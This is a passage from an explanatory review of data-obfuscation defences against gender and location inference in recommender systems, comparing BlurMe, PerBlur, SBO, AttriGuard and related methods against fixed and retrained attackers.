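None of the users whose data trained the models had cloaked anything, so the study tests only a fixed attacker. If the attacker retrained on cloaked data, a hidden group could become a clue. A missing group of 2,300 pages is easier to notice than a single missing Like, because almost everyone has liked only a tiny fraction of all pages. Suppose half of the people without a trait like at least one page in a certain group, and everyone with the trait hides that group. A retrained model could learn that having no visible Likes in the group doubles the odds of the trait. A few such groups together would be strong evidence. The clue would be weaker if many people without the trait also hid the group, for example because they disliked the ads.

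Hiding groups of Likes might help if the platform switches to naive Bayes. In the earlier example, a user with ten pages about one singer had to hide eight Likes. If NMF had put all ten pages in one group, the user could have hidden them all at once, leaving no related Likes for the model to double-count. Goethals and colleagues tested only logistic regression, so it is unclear how often this would work with real profiles.

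Advertisers can also adapt by moving the cutoff. Goethals notes that they would choose a cutoff to suit the campaign's budget and adjust it as results came in, and that the cutoffs large platforms use are trade secrets.

A platform willing to offer cloaking could instead rerun the single-Like device every night. This would keep John below the cutoff, probably with fewer than 26 hidden Likes, and would adjust to new pages and changes in his tastes. But the platform would have to keep estimating how likely he is to be a Republican to stop advertisers from acting on the estimate. With group cloaking, it needs that estimate only once and can then follow a fixed rule about which pages to ignore. The better choice depends on whether the user minds the platform making the inference or only the ads.

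Both versions need the platform's cooperation. Without it, users could avoid liking revealing pages, but many services build their records from ordinary use. Someone who wanted to hide a group of Christian bands from Spotify would have to stop listening to them there. Goethals and colleagues argue that platforms have reasons to cooperate, because users who can hide part of their data may be less likely to opt out of tracking altogether, and because voluntary controls might head off stricter laws. This seems optimistic for a company that makes its money from targeted ads. Group cloaking withholds more data than the single-Like version and keeps withholding it, so the company would have more to lose by offering it.

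## Hiding gender in ratings with BlurMe and its successors

Users who don't trust a platform to cloak their data can add false entries to their own records instead. BlurMe (Weinsberg, Bhagat and Ioannidis, 2012) does this for film ratings. It adds ratings to each user's record for films typical of the other gender, so that a man's record, for example, looks more like a woman's. It was still the leading method of its kind in 2019, and its successors are mostly attempts to fix its flaws. All of these methods treat gender as binary because the public rating data do.

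### How BlurMe picks the films

Most of the tests use MovieLens-1m, which has 6,040 users, 3,706 films and about a million ratings of one to five stars. Men make up 72% of the users.

BlurMe first trains a logistic regression to predict gender. Like the advertiser's score for Likes, the model is a weighted sum, but it uses the number of stars the user gave each film (0 for an unrated film) and converts the total into a probability that the user is a woman. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the users whose gender is known. BlurMe then puts films with large positive weights on a female list and films with large negative weights on a male list. It repeats this process on different parts of the data and orders each list by the films' average rank.

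BlurMe then adds films from the opposite list to each profile, up to a set percentage of the user's existing ratings. At the 5% setting, a man with 100 ratings gets five more. Each false rating is either the film's average rating or a prediction of what the user would have given it, and the choice makes almost no difference. BlurMe can pick films from the list at random, favour those with high weights when picking at random, or greedily take the highest film on the list that the user hasn't rated.

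Strucks, Slokom and Larson (2019), in *BlurM(or)e*, give the original results against a fixed attacker:

| How BlurMe picks films | Attacker's accuracy, no extra ratings | 1% extra | 5% extra | 10% extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 80.2% | 77.6% | 71.5% | 61.1% |
| At random, favouring high weights | 80.2% | 75.2% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| Greedy | 80.2% | 57.7% | 17.3% | 2.5% |

An invented example shows why the greedy strategy has such a strong effect. Suppose a man's score is −3, where a negative score means "man", and each film from the top of the female list adds 0.6. Adding five of these films raises his score to zero, where the model rates both genders equally likely. Adding ten raises it to +3, and the model then gives "woman" the same probability it originally gave "man".

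BlurMe adds films to a user's profile but leaves existing ratings unchanged. A test in Strucks's (2019) thesis, *Protecting Implicit Sensitive Information from Inference Attacks*, supports this choice. Strucks replaced every rating with a 1, so that the table showed only who had rated what, and the attacker's AUC stayed at 0.81. The attacker therefore infers gender from which films people watch, and hardly at all from how much they like them.

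### Why 2.5% is a bad result

Strucks, Slokom and Larson pointed out that when BlurMe reduces an attacker's accuracy to 2.5%, an attacker who knows the data has been altered can reverse every answer and be right 97.5% of the time. Without BlurMe, the same attacker is right 80.2% of the time. Even at the 5% setting, the reversed answers are right 82.7% of the time, so BlurMe has made gender easier to infer.

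This happens because BlurMe uses each person's true gender to choose which ratings to add, so the added ratings reveal it. Before the defence, the model misclassified some men as women because of their unusual tastes. BlurMe pushes these men further towards "woman", as it does all other men, so reversing the model's predictions now classifies them correctly too. The decoy Like in the earlier example backfired in the same way.

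The defender should aim for an AUC or balanced accuracy of 0.5, because an attacker who scores below that can do better by reversing the predictions. Plain accuracy is misleading because 72% of MovieLens users are men, so always guessing "man" would be 72% accurate. Strucks and colleagues criticise the BlurMe study for measuring the original threat with AUC but the defence with accuracy.

In his thesis, Strucks preferred a target accuracy near zero rather than 0.5, arguing that a company that bought the inferred genders would then have mostly false information. But if the company knew the true gender of 20 users, it would find 19 or 20 of the predictions wrong and could reverse all the predictions to recover most users' genders.

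Reversal is harder if only a few people use BlurMe, because the attacker has to work out whose answers to reverse. Use by a few people is also closer to BlurMe's original purpose, and Weinsberg and colleagues altered only a tenth of the data at a time. If a tenth of users are protected, an attacker who accepts all the model's answers is right about 72% of the time, and one who reverses them all is right only 28% of the time.

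### Spikes in the film counts

The greedy strategy adds the same films to nearly everyone's profile. Every MovieLens user has rated at least 20 films, so at the 10% setting every man gets at least two additions, and the film at the top of the female list is in all 4,331 men's profiles. Strucks and colleagues show that *Persuasion*, a Jane Austen adaptation, ends up with about ten times as many ratings as it started with, which appears as a spike on a chart of ratings per film.

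An attacker can tell from a spike that someone has altered the data and which films to distrust. Real attackers wouldn't have the original counts, so they would have to check the films' popularity against another source, such as IMDb. Strucks was confident that this would work but didn't test it.

An attacker could probably ignore the suspicious films and still infer gender almost as well. Strucks found 76 films that men and women rated significantly differently. A model using only those 76 had an AUC of 0.80, almost the same as with the whole table, but a model using 3,211 other films and none of the 76 still reached 0.79. A model given only the number of films of each genre a person had rated also reached 0.80. With 20 random ratings per user the AUC was 0.69, and going beyond 200 ratings improved it very little.

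### BlurM(or)e's cap on each film

BlurM(or)e, the 2019 successor, adds films in the same greedy way but drops a film from the list once its number of ratings has doubled. The next user gets the next film down, so users whom the method reaches late get somewhat weaker disguises. It then deletes as many ratings as it added, choosing them at random from users with at least 200, whose gender the classifier can already infer without the extra data. The table keeps almost exactly its original size, and *Persuasion* merely doubles. (Seven films lost all their ratings and disappeared from the data, which Strucks thought a rule protecting rarely rated films could prevent.)

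The original BlurMe code was not available, so Strucks and colleagues wrote their own version for comparison. Their attacker guessed gender correctly 76% of the time on unaltered data. With 10% extra ratings, this fell to 2% under BlurMe and 19% under BlurM(or)e. An attacker who reversed the guesses against BlurM(or)e would be right 81% of the time, so that setting also leaves users more exposed than no defence. Strucks estimated that about 2% extra ratings would bring the attacker's accuracy to around 50%.

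The cap hides the alteration from someone looking at a chart, but a classifier can still detect it. For his thesis, Strucks trained a logistic regression to tell 3,020 unaltered MovieLens profiles from 3,020 altered ones. It was right 99.5% of the time for BlurMe and 97.7% for BlurM(or)e. An attacker who can identify altered profiles could reverse the gender predictions for those profiles only, which removes the protection that a lone BlurMe user gets from being in the minority.

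Those figures slightly overstate how well the detector works. When Strucks gave it two halves of the unaltered data, it still told them apart 68% of the time. The halves were the first and last users in the file, and the films that distinguished the first half included several released in 2000, such as *Almost Famous* and *Meet the Parents*, so the two groups had presumably joined at different times. Even so, 68% is far below 97.7%.

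Strucks tried to hide the alterations from the detector by adding films that it associated with genuine profiles and removing films that it associated with altered ones. The existing detector's accuracy dropped to about 51%, no better than guessing. But when he trained a new detector on the newly altered data, it was right at least 96% of the time.

His other attempt, BlurMeBetter, alters fewer profiles. It leaves a profile alone if the model already gets the user's gender wrong or if its confidence is below a threshold. With the threshold at 99%, it skipped 2,756 of the 6,040 users. At the 10% setting, the detector's accuracy fell to 79%, and the gender attacker was right 19% of the time. Many of that 19% must be users whose gender the model had identified correctly with less than 99% confidence, and who therefore got no protection.

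BlurMeBetter had its best results on a sample of 400 users from Flixster, another film site. The gender attacker's AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.44, and the detector did no better than on unaltered data. BlurMeBetter did much worse on 400 users of LibimSeTi, a Czech dating site where people rate each other's profiles. Users mostly rate the opposite sex, so the attacker started with an AUC of 0.99, and adding 10% more ratings lowered it only to 0.76.

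### What happens when the attacker rescales the ratings

The replication also turned up a problem that has nothing to do with anyone detecting the defence. Before training a model, it is common to rescale the inputs, for instance by dividing every rating by five so that all values lie between 0 and 1. When Strucks and colleagues did this, BlurMe's greedy strategy lost most of its effect:

| Scale of the ratings | Attacker's accuracy, no extra ratings | 1% extra | 5% extra | 10% extra |
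|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 76% | 54% | 15% | 2% |
| 0 to 1 | 81% | 78% | 74% | 70% |

Strucks could not explain the difference. A likely reason is that standard logistic regression software penalises large weights. If every rating shrinks to a fifth of its size, the weights have to be five times as large to give the same score. The penalty depends on the squares of the weights, so it becomes 25 times as large. Training then favours small weights spread over many films, so a few false ratings change the score much less. This would also explain why the rescaled model was better even before false ratings were added, since a model that relies on a few films with extreme weights tends to do worse on people who weren't in its training data.

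The 70% doesn't show how much real information the attacker kept, because always answering "man" would do slightly better. Even so, rescaling the ratings, a routine choice that an attacker might make without having heard of BlurMe, changed the result from 2% to 70%. *Towards user-oriented privacy for recommender system data* (Slokom, Hanjalic and Larson, 2021) also rescaled the ratings, in a different way, and tuned the classifier's settings. Adding 10% extra ratings with BlurMe still cut the AUC from 0.87 to 0.22. So rescaling doesn't always defeat the method, but a test with one version of one classifier is weak evidence of how well BlurMe would work against a different attacker.

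### Why recommendations seemed to improve

Weinsberg and colleagues found that prediction errors fell as BlurMe added more false ratings, even though false ratings ought to make recommendations worse. The replication found the same. Its root-mean-square error, the typical gap between predicted and actual stars with large misses counting extra, fell from 0.877 on the original data to 0.839 with BlurMe at 10% and 0.847 with BlurM(or)e.

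Weinsberg and colleagues suggested that the extra ratings help by making the table less empty. That can't be the whole explanation, because BlurM(or)e deletes as many ratings as it adds. Strucks and colleagues thought the additions might help people with very few ratings, whose preferences are hardest to predict. At the 10% setting, someone with 20 ratings ends up with 22.

The error may have fallen simply because some of the false ratings were among those used to test the recommender. The replication set each false rating to the film's average, rounded to a whole star, which makes it very easy to predict. At the 10% setting, about 9% of all ratings in the BlurMe table are false. If the recommender predicted those perfectly and was no better than before on the real ones, the error would fall to 0.836, very close to the measured 0.839. The same calculation for the 5% setting gives 0.854, and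 the measured error was 0.855.

Slokom and colleagues avoided this problem by setting aside a fifth of each user's real ratings for testing and altering only the rest. With BlurMe at 5%, the average error fell by less than 1% on MovieLens, from 0.753 to 0.748 stars, and by more than 2% on Flixster. The benefit may be real, but it is small, and better rating predictions don't necessarily mean better recommendations. Strucks mentions a drawback that prediction error doesn't measure. A recommender doesn't suggest films that a user has already rated, so a man with a false rating for *Persuasion* will never be offered it.

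### PerBlur: additions to suit the user

Slokom and colleagues designed PerBlur (short for personalised blurring) to choose additions that users might plausibly have made themselves. Their example is *Gone with the Wind*, which is typical of female users. If every man hiding his gender had it in his profile, the trick would be obvious. Some men would also not want it there because it romanticises the old American South.

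For each user, PerBlur finds other people with similar ratings and counts how many of them have rated each film, to estimate how likely the user is to watch it. It keeps only the films among the 50 most typical of the other gender and adds them in order of that count, highest first. It also uses BlurM(or)e's doubling cap. The limit of 50 is needed because without it, the added films suited users so well that the attacker could infer gender as well as from unaltered data.

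The 50-film limit conflicts with the cap, however, which lets a film's ratings at most double. Giving men 10% more ratings takes about 75,000 additions, or 1,500 for each of the 50 films, but doubling the average film's ratings adds only 270. Many users presumably got fewer additions than the 10% setting implies.

Slokom and colleagues also wanted users to understand the additions, and a man can easily see why *Gone with the Wind* would disguise him. But the two films most strongly associated with men in Strucks's version were *Grand Hotel*, a 1932 drama, and *Simply Irresistible*, a romantic comedy, and a woman might reasonably doubt that a romantic comedy would make her look like a man. Logistic regression can give extreme weights to films that few people have rated, which may explain these two results.

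PerBlur has an optional second step that removes about as many ratings as it added. The greedy version of this step starts with the films most typical of the user's own gender, so a man's rating of *Apocalypse Now* might be removed. Slokom and colleagues also tested removal with BlurMe, so the effects can be separated. The table shows a fixed attacker's AUC on MovieLens, which was 0.87 without any defence.

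| Method | 1% extra | 2% extra | 5% extra | 10% extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlurMe, additions only | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| BlurMe, random removal | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.13 |
| BlurMe, greedy removal | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| PerBlur, additions only | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| PerBlur, greedy removal | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.14 |

At the 2% setting, PerBlur's additions lower the AUC by 0.11, and greedy removal lowers it by another 0.23. Removal also lowers the AUC more than addition does at the 1% setting on Flixster and on music data from Last.fm. Removing random films at the 2% setting has no effect, so the benefit of removal depends on which films are removed.

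Part of removal's advantage comes from how PerBlur distributes removals across users. Additions are proportional to the length of a profile, but removals are spread evenly over all users except those with very few ratings. At the 2% setting, each of these users loses about three films. Someone with 50 ratings therefore gains one film and loses about three, and since AUC counts every user equally, people with short profiles affect it a great deal. Slokom and colleagues did not test removal without additions, so the effect of removal alone is unknown.

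Too much obfuscation also weakens PerBlur's protection. With greedy removal and 10% extra ratings, the attacker's AUC falls to 0.14, but reversing the ranking turns that into 0.86, almost the AUC before obfuscation. Slokom and colleagues therefore chose settings that bring the AUC close to 0.5, the level of random guessing.

The right setting depends on the attacker. On the Last.fm data, 5% additions brought the logistic regression to 0.49, close to random guessing. A support vector machine, another common classifier, scored 0.34 on the same altered data. Reversing its predictions would give an attacker 0.66, not far below the 0.72 that it scored with no defence.

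### What PerBlur does to recommendations

Slokom and colleagues measured recommendation quality by having the recommender rank each held-out test film among 1,000 films that the user had not rated. Once PerBlur adds a film to a user's profile, that film can no longer be recommended to them, so the researchers chose the 1,000 only from films missing from the user's profile in every version of the data under comparison. This makes the comparison fair within a run, but it means that scores from separate runs are not directly comparable.

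Their main finding is that PerBlur can hide gender with little or no loss of quality. On MovieLens, PerBlur's additions left the NDCG unchanged, while BlurMe's lowered it by 6%. But the two methods were not giving the same protection:

| Method on MovieLens | Attacker's AUC | NDCG on original data, same run | NDCG on altered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlurMe, 5% additions | 0.48 | 0.163 | 0.154 |
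| PerBlur, 5% additions | 0.59 | 0.163 | 0.164 |
| PerBlur, 2% additions and greedy removal | 0.53 | 0.163 | 0.153 |

PerBlur's additions preserved recommendation quality, but an attacker could still infer gender from the ratings. Once greedy removal had brought the attacker's AUC near 0.5, PerBlur's recommendation quality also fell by 6%. On this data set, matching the additions to people's tastes seems to have brought no benefit at equal protection. Greedy removal also reduced quality by 7% on Flixster and 6% on Last.fm, although the Last.fm figure could be partly chance because that data set has only 884 users.

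The losses fell unevenly on men and women. MovieLens recommendations were already worse for women, with an NDCG of 0.148 against 0.170 for men. PerBlur's additions lowered the women's score to 0.144 and raised the men's to 0.172, widening the gap from 0.022 to 0.028. BlurMe widened it by about as much and made recommendations worse for both groups. On Flixster, PerBlur narrowed the gap slightly. Slokom and colleagues recommend checking for such effects, which no one had previously reported for this kind of defence.

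They also argue that obfuscation can make recommendations less stereotyped. They measure this by the share of correct recommendations that are highly typical of the user's own gender. With greedy removal on MovieLens, the share from the ten most typical films fell from 0.20% to 0.03% for women and from 0.45% to 0.05% for men. Random removal made little difference.

Whether this is a benefit depends on the user. A recommendation counted as correct only if the person had chosen that film, so the fall means the recommender missed more of the female-typical films that women had watched. Someone tired of romantic comedies may be glad, but the service is less useful to someone who loves them. Slokom and colleagues assume people will like the change but did not ask any users.

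### The attacker that PerBlur assumes

PerBlur is meant for cases where someone gets the entire table of ratings, through a data breach or because a new owner finds new uses for it. The method uses each user's gender to choose which ratings to add and remove, so a platform must know or infer every user's gender to apply it. The platform must also discard the original table, or a thief could take that instead.

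Slokom and colleagues test an attacker who doesn't know the data has been altered, but they stop at 0.5 because an attacker might find out and reverse the answers. Such an attacker could also retrain on altered profiles. Later work addresses that case, including *Making Alice Appear Like Bob* (Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues, 2024), which uses PerBlur as its baseline.

The BlurMe researchers had moved on to other approaches much earlier. *Recommending with an Agenda* (Bhagat, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2013) describes a recommender that asks new users to rate films chosen to expose their gender, rather than waiting for revealing ratings. *Privacy Tradeoffs in Predictive Analytics* (Ioannidis, Montanari and colleagues, 2014), by several of the same researchers, works out rules for what a user and a rating service should tell each other from the start, instead of disguising a finished profile.

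## Removing stereotypical items and testing against a retrained attacker

BlurMe and PerBlur can lower an attacker's AUC to about 0.5, but their tests used an attacker trained on unaltered data. Escobedo and colleagues tested their own method, stereotypicality-based obfuscation (SBO), against an attacker trained on the altered data. SBO gave some protection when it removed items, but made gender much easier to infer when it added them.

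### How the method chooses what to remove

SBO first scores every item by how much more common it is in one group than in the other. If a is the share of men who have played an item and b is the share of women, then

score for men = (a − b) ÷ (the larger of a and b)

An item played by 30% of men and 10% of women scores (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.3, or 0.67, for men and −0.67 for women. An item equally common in both groups scores zero.

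A user's score is the mean or median score of the items in their record, using the item scores for their own gender. A man with three films that score 0.67, 0.2 and −0.3 has a mean of 0.19. SBO alters only the records of users who score at or above the average for all users. *Meta-Learning and Targeted Differential Privacy* (Müllner, Kowald and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of about 0.13 on MovieLens, so this man would qualify.

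For each selected user, SBO takes the most stereotypical items, up to 10% of the record, and removes each one with a probability equal to its score. If a man's record has 100 films, up to ten are candidates for removal, and a candidate with a score of 0.67 has a 67% chance of being removed.

Removing items at random, rather than always, can keep the removals themselves from revealing gender. If every man who had played the item in the example removed it with a probability of 0.67, 10% of men would still have it, the same share as among women, and a retrained attacker could learn nothing from that item. If all the men removed it, anyone who still had it would be a woman. SBO achieves this balance only in part, because it alters only some users and at most a tenth of each record. Balancing single items also doesn't balance combinations of them.

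The score is unreliable for rare items. A MovieLens film watched by two women and three men scores 0.41 for women, because the data contains far fewer women than men. If one of those women had been a man, the film would score 0.37 for men. Many of the extreme scores probably come from chance differences like this.

### What removal achieved

Escobedo and colleagues used MovieLens-1m and a Last.fm data set of 9,364 listeners and about 100,000 pieces of music. After altering the data, they trained a small neural network to predict gender from the altered records of four fifths of the users and tested it on the rest, repeating this five times so that every user was tested once. They also trained three recommenders on the altered data. BPR-MF is a form of matrix factorisation, LightGCN works on a graph that links users to items, and MultVAE is a neural network that compresses each record and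 reconstructs it.

| Data and defence | Attacker's balanced accuracy | NDCG, BPR-MF | NDCG, LightGCN | NDCG, MultVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, none | 0.618 | 0.345 | 0.366 | 0.365 |
| SBO, removing items | 0.566 | 0.340 | 0.361 | 0.359 |
| SBO, adding items | 0.833 | 0.287 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| Always adding the top items | 0.875 | 0.311 | 0.347 | 0.350 |
| Removing random items | 0.608 | 0.290 | 0.312 | 0.316 |
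| Adding random items | 0.597 | 0.339 | 0.359 | 0.372 |
| PerBlur, adding items | 0.616 | 0.334 | 0.358 | 0.358 |
| PerBlur with removal | 0.660 | 0.344 | 0.366 | 0.366 |
| Last.fm, none | 0.550 | 0.114 | 0.177 | 0.148 |
| SBO, removing items | 0.514 | 0.114 | 0.173 | 0.144 |

Guessing scores 0.5, so removal took away a little under half of the attacker's advantage over guessing on MovieLens and almost three quarters on Last.fm. NDCG fell by about 2% or less on MovieLens and by at most 3% on Last.fm. On MovieLens, lowering the removal limit from 10% of each record to 5% looks like the better tradeoff. The attacker's balanced accuracy was then 0.579, which preserves three quarters of the reduction, and no recommender lost more than 0.3% of its NDCG.

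Random removal hurt recommendations far more, by 13–16%, and protected users less. This may be because the most stereotypical films are often obscure and give a recommender little information about anybody's taste.

PerBlur's results are the clearest warning about fixed attackers. When Slokom and colleagues tested it on a fixed attacker, 10% extra ratings cut the AUC from 0.87 to 0.43. Against the retrained attacker, PerBlur's additions left balanced accuracy almost unchanged, and the version with removal raised it. (Escobedo and colleagues had to write some of the PerBlur code themselves, so their version may differ from the original.)

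Some of the other published figures look wrong. Escobedo and colleagues also tried always removing the most stereotypical items, with no randomness, and the attacker still reached 0.612 on MovieLens. But every figure for this variant is the same to four decimal places at the 5% and 10% limits, on both data sets, so the limit seems to have had no effect. On Last.fm, the variants that add stereotypical items, alone or combined with removal, also all produced identical figures. If these variants left the data unaltered, BPR-MF's NDCG varied by more than 6% through chance alone, more than any loss from SBO's removals.

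### How a disguise becomes a clue

Only a retrained attacker could have produced the jump to 0.83–0.88. A fixed attacker would have labeled many men as women because they had added women's films, and its balanced accuracy would have dropped.

As with BlurMe, the additions backfire because they depend on each user's true gender. Suppose that 10% of women and 2% of men have seen a film, which gives it a score of 0.8 for women. SBO selects half of the men and adds the film, with a probability of 0.8, to the record of each one who hasn't seen it. About 41% of men now have it in their records, so a film that was five times as common among women is now about four times as common among men. SBO also draws its additions from the top of the same list for everyone, so the same few films appear in many men's records. A network trained on these records has an easier task than before, because it only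 needs to recognise the added films.

Removal leaves less of a trace. Most people haven't seen most films, so a deleted film looks just like one the user never watched.

Chen, Boreli and colleagues had already found the same problem on Facebook in *On the Effectiveness of Obfuscation Techniques in Online Social Networks* (2014), and measured how many people have to use a defence before it starts to fail. They collected 1.9 million public profiles and inferred gender from the films people listed. Without a defence, their best classifier was right more than 80% of the time. They chose items to add or remove with the chi-squared statistic, which compares how often an item occurs in a group with how often it would occur if it were unrelated to the trait. This doesn't require knowing which classifier the attacker uses.

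Many users needed to add only two or three films to bring a fixed attacker's accuracy below 50%. The researchers then retrained the attacker on data that included altered profiles. Each participant added, removed or replaced half as many items as their profile contained. If only one person took part, the attacker was right about that person 45% of the time. If 10% of users took part, it was right about them 75% of the time, and if 20% took part, it was right 85% of the time when they added or replaced items. Accuracy also rose when participants removed items, but by less.

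Such low participation is enough because most items are rare. Suppose 10% of women and 1% of men list a film. If a tenth of the men add it, nearly 11% of men have it, and listing it is no longer evidence that a user is a woman. A man who adds ten such films is even worse off, since few women will have all ten.

As more people altered their profiles, those who altered nothing became harder to classify, because the attacker was learning from misleading profiles. The defence therefore protected them but left the people who used it worse off.

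Choosing at random among items typical of the other gender didn't solve the problem, since men were still adding women's films. Choosing items based on the latest data worked better. It hid newcomers well among people who had used the old list, but the early users remained exposed. When users joined gradually and each chose from the latest data, the attacker's accuracy rose until about 20% had joined and then levelled off. Chen, Boreli and colleagues concluded that users might have to coordinate their changes to stay protected in the long run.

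They also surveyed people about which films they would be willing to add, and got 158 usable responses. People preferred popular, well-rated films, and some would accept only films they actually liked. The researchers therefore listed 69 popular, highly rated films and chose the most effective ones for each user. In a test against a fixed attacker, this worked almost as well as choosing from all films. But a retrained attacker would learn a short, shared list fastest. An attacker could also install the app and see what it recommends.

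### Was the attacker strong enough?

Escobedo and colleagues retrained their attacker, but it may have been weak. It reached a balanced accuracy of only 0.618 on unaltered MovieLens data, while Slokom and colleagues' plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.87.

These two figures are not directly comparable. AUC depends only on how a model ranks people, while balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold used to classify them. Suppose a model gives every woman a 30–45% chance of being a woman and every man a 5–25% chance. Its AUC is 1, because every woman ranks above every man. But with a threshold of 50%, it classifies everyone as a man, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5.

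A badly placed cutoff probably doesn't explain the gap. Escobedo and colleagues weighted the two genders differently in training to make up for the larger number of men, which should have put the cutoff in a reasonable place. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.87 corresponds to a balanced accuracy of about 0.79 at the best cutoff.

Müllner and colleagues provide a better comparison, because they used the same measure, the same MovieLens data and the same general type of network. After they tuned its settings, their network reached 0.743 on undefended data. The earlier attacker's advantage over guessing was therefore only about half as large. Their network also used the star ratings, but Strucks found that these add almost nothing. A tuned attacker might well score higher than 0.566 on SBO's altered records, but Müllner and colleagues did not test SBO's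 removals.

The Last.fm result is even harder to interpret, because the attacker was barely better than guessing before any defence was applied. Music listening can reveal a good deal about gender, since Slokom and colleagues' logistic regression predicted it with an AUC of 0.77 on a different Last.fm data set.

Outside knowledge can also strengthen an attacker. Roy, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look on Gender Stereotypes in Movie Recommender Systems*, asked 630 people which genres they liked and used the answers to label genres as typical of men or women. Gender inference on MovieLens and on Yahoo's film ratings improved when the attacker used each user's totals for the two kinds of genre as well as their ratings. Removing a few revealing films would barely change these totals for someone who has watched 200.

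### Replacing stereotypical items at random

Müllner and colleagues' own defence uses SBO's item score but replaces items instead of removing them. In the most stereotypical part of each user's record, it keeps each rating with a set probability and otherwise swaps it for a random rating of a random film. This technique comes from differential privacy, a mathematical approach to limiting what data can reveal. At the strictest setting, the defence replaces about 47% of the ratings it is applied to.

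Applying this to everything worked badly. The defence replaced nearly half of all MovieLens ratings with random ones, but a retrained, retuned attacker still scored 0.718, down from 0.743. The recommender's average error rose by 10%. Ratings of so many films are related to gender that an attacker can still infer it from a random half of a long record.

Concentrating on the most stereotypical ratings worked better. The attacker did worst when a coin flip decided whether to replace each of the most stereotypical 70% of ratings in a record, so that random ratings replaced about a third of the record. The average user score then fell from 0.13 to 0.04. Going beyond 70% made inference easier again, because the defence began to replace films typical of the other gender, which had been helping to hide the user. Recommendation errors were about the same as when the researchers chose the same number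 of ratings at random, so targeting stereotypical ratings added protection with little further loss of accuracy, although replacing ratings did increase errors overall.

Both this method and SBO need users' gender to score the items, and Müllner and colleagues acknowledge that this creates its own risk. They also caution that a different attacker might give different results. Other recent work, such as *RAID* (Feng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), leaves the records unchanged and changes how the recommender learns from them.

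### AttriGuard's changes to mislead a classifier

*AttriGuard* (Jia and Gong, 2018) does not need to know the user's private trait. It is designed to run on the user's side, for example as a browser extension, and alters the user's public ratings before an attacker collects them. It borrows a technique from attacks on machine learning, making small changes to an input so that a classifier gets it wrong.

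AttriGuard's test case was the city where a person lives or has lived, with 25 possible answers. AttriGuard trains its own classifier on data from people who have made their city public. For each of the 25 cities, it then looks for the smallest set of changes that would make the classifier predict that city, repeatedly changing the rating that moves the prediction furthest towards it. Finally, it picks one of the cities at random and makes the corresponding changes.

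The random choice is weighted towards common cities and cities that need few changes, and the user sets a budget for the average number of changes. Suppose there are only two cities, and the classifier already predicts that a user lives in London. Choosing London requires no changes, and choosing Paris requires eight. With a budget of four changes, AttriGuard can choose each city half the time. With a budget of two, it can choose Paris only a quarter of the time.

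Disguising a user's city as a randomly chosen one protects against the reversal that defeated BlurMe, because reversing the disguise doesn't lead back to the real city. A small budget weakens this protection because it often leaves the profile unchanged.

Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on the app ratings of 16,238 Google Play users. Without a defence, a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) correctly identified a user's city 44% of the time, logistic regression 43% and a neural network 39%. Always guessing the most common city would be right 10% of the time. Changing about four ratings per user cut the accuracy of several attackers by 75%, to roughly that level. These users had rated 23 apps on average, so this altered about a sixth of a typical profile.

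AttriGuard gave the same protection as BlurMe with far fewer changes and less loss of recommendation accuracy. It still worked when the attacker and defender trained on data from entirely different people, keeping the attacker's accuracy below 15%, compared with about 10% when both used the same training data.

Four of the attackers tried to adapt. One applied AttriGuard to the profiles in its own training data and trained a neural network on the results, much as a retrained attacker would. It did no better than the ordinary network. Jia and Gong explain that this kind of training is known to be weak against changes found step by step. The random choice of city probably helps too, because AttriGuard can make people from one city look like residents of up to 24 others. In Chen, Boreli and colleagues' study, the men all disguised themselves as women, which gave the attacker a consistent pattern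 to learn.

Another attacker first tried to clean the data by approximating the whole table of ratings with 500 underlying factors, to remove odd individual changes. Its accuracy started at only 27% but fell the most slowly. Once AttriGuard was changing more than three ratings per user, only the random forest was more accurate. With more changes, this attacker's accuracy also approached 10%.

These tests are encouraging, but all four adaptive attackers used the neural network, which was the least accurate of the three ordinary classifiers. A random forest trained on altered profiles might have done better. Jia and Gong also acknowledge that an attacker might find a better way to detect the changes.

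AttriGuard was also tested on only a single release of each profile. Real users keep rating apps, so AttriGuard would have to keep adjusting their profiles. If it chose a new random city each time, an attacker who had saved the earlier versions could compare them, and the ratings that never changed would point to the real city.

Users can also split their activity instead of falsifying it. In *A Practical Defense against Attribute Inference Attacks in Session-based Recommendations*, Zhang, Gao and Chen (2020) present a Chrome extension that divides a person's actions among several dummy identities and combines the recommendations each one receives. They report that this made attribute inference much less accurate on two data sets, with little loss in recommendation quality. But the platform still receives all of the person's real actions, so it could reassemble the record if it could tell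 that the identities shared a device.

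## Methods with mathematical guarantees

Researchers tested the defences described so far only against particular attackers, so a better attacker might defeat them. A proof can provide a guarantee that holds against every possible attacker, or show that no other set of changes would protect a user better. But a proof depends on assumptions about the data and the attacker that may not hold in practice.

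### Making a profile look average

*Optimal Forgery and Suppression of Ratings for Privacy Enhancement in Recommendation Systems* (Parra-Arnau, Rebollo-Monedero and Forné, 2013) treats users as exposed if their interests are unusual. The method sorts a user's ratings into categories, such as film genres, and ignores the scores, because rating a book about overcoming depression reveals an interest in the subject whatever the score. To look more ordinary, the user can withhold some ratings and forge others.

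They measure exposure with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the share q of the user's ratings in each category with the population's share p:

D = q₁ ln(q₁ ÷ p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂ ÷ p₂) + … + qₙ ln(qₙ ÷ pₙ)

The divergence is zero if the two profiles match and grows as they differ more. It can be read as the average evidence per action, measured in nats when using natural logarithms, that the actions follow this user's profile rather than the population's. At 0.20 nats, ten independent actions would typically multiply the odds that they follow the user's profile by about seven.

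Suppose a user has 70% of her actions in the first category, 20% in the second and 10% in the third, while the population's shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. The three terms are 0.39, −0.08 and −0.11, so the divergence is 0.20 nats. If she has 100 actions and suppresses 30 in the first category, her shares become 57%, 29% and 14%, and the divergence falls to 0.08 nats.

| Change to her 100 actions | Actions in each category afterwards | Divergence (nats) |
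|---|---|---|
| None | 70, 20, 10 | 0.20 |
| Suppress 30 in the first category | 40, 20, 10 | 0.08 |
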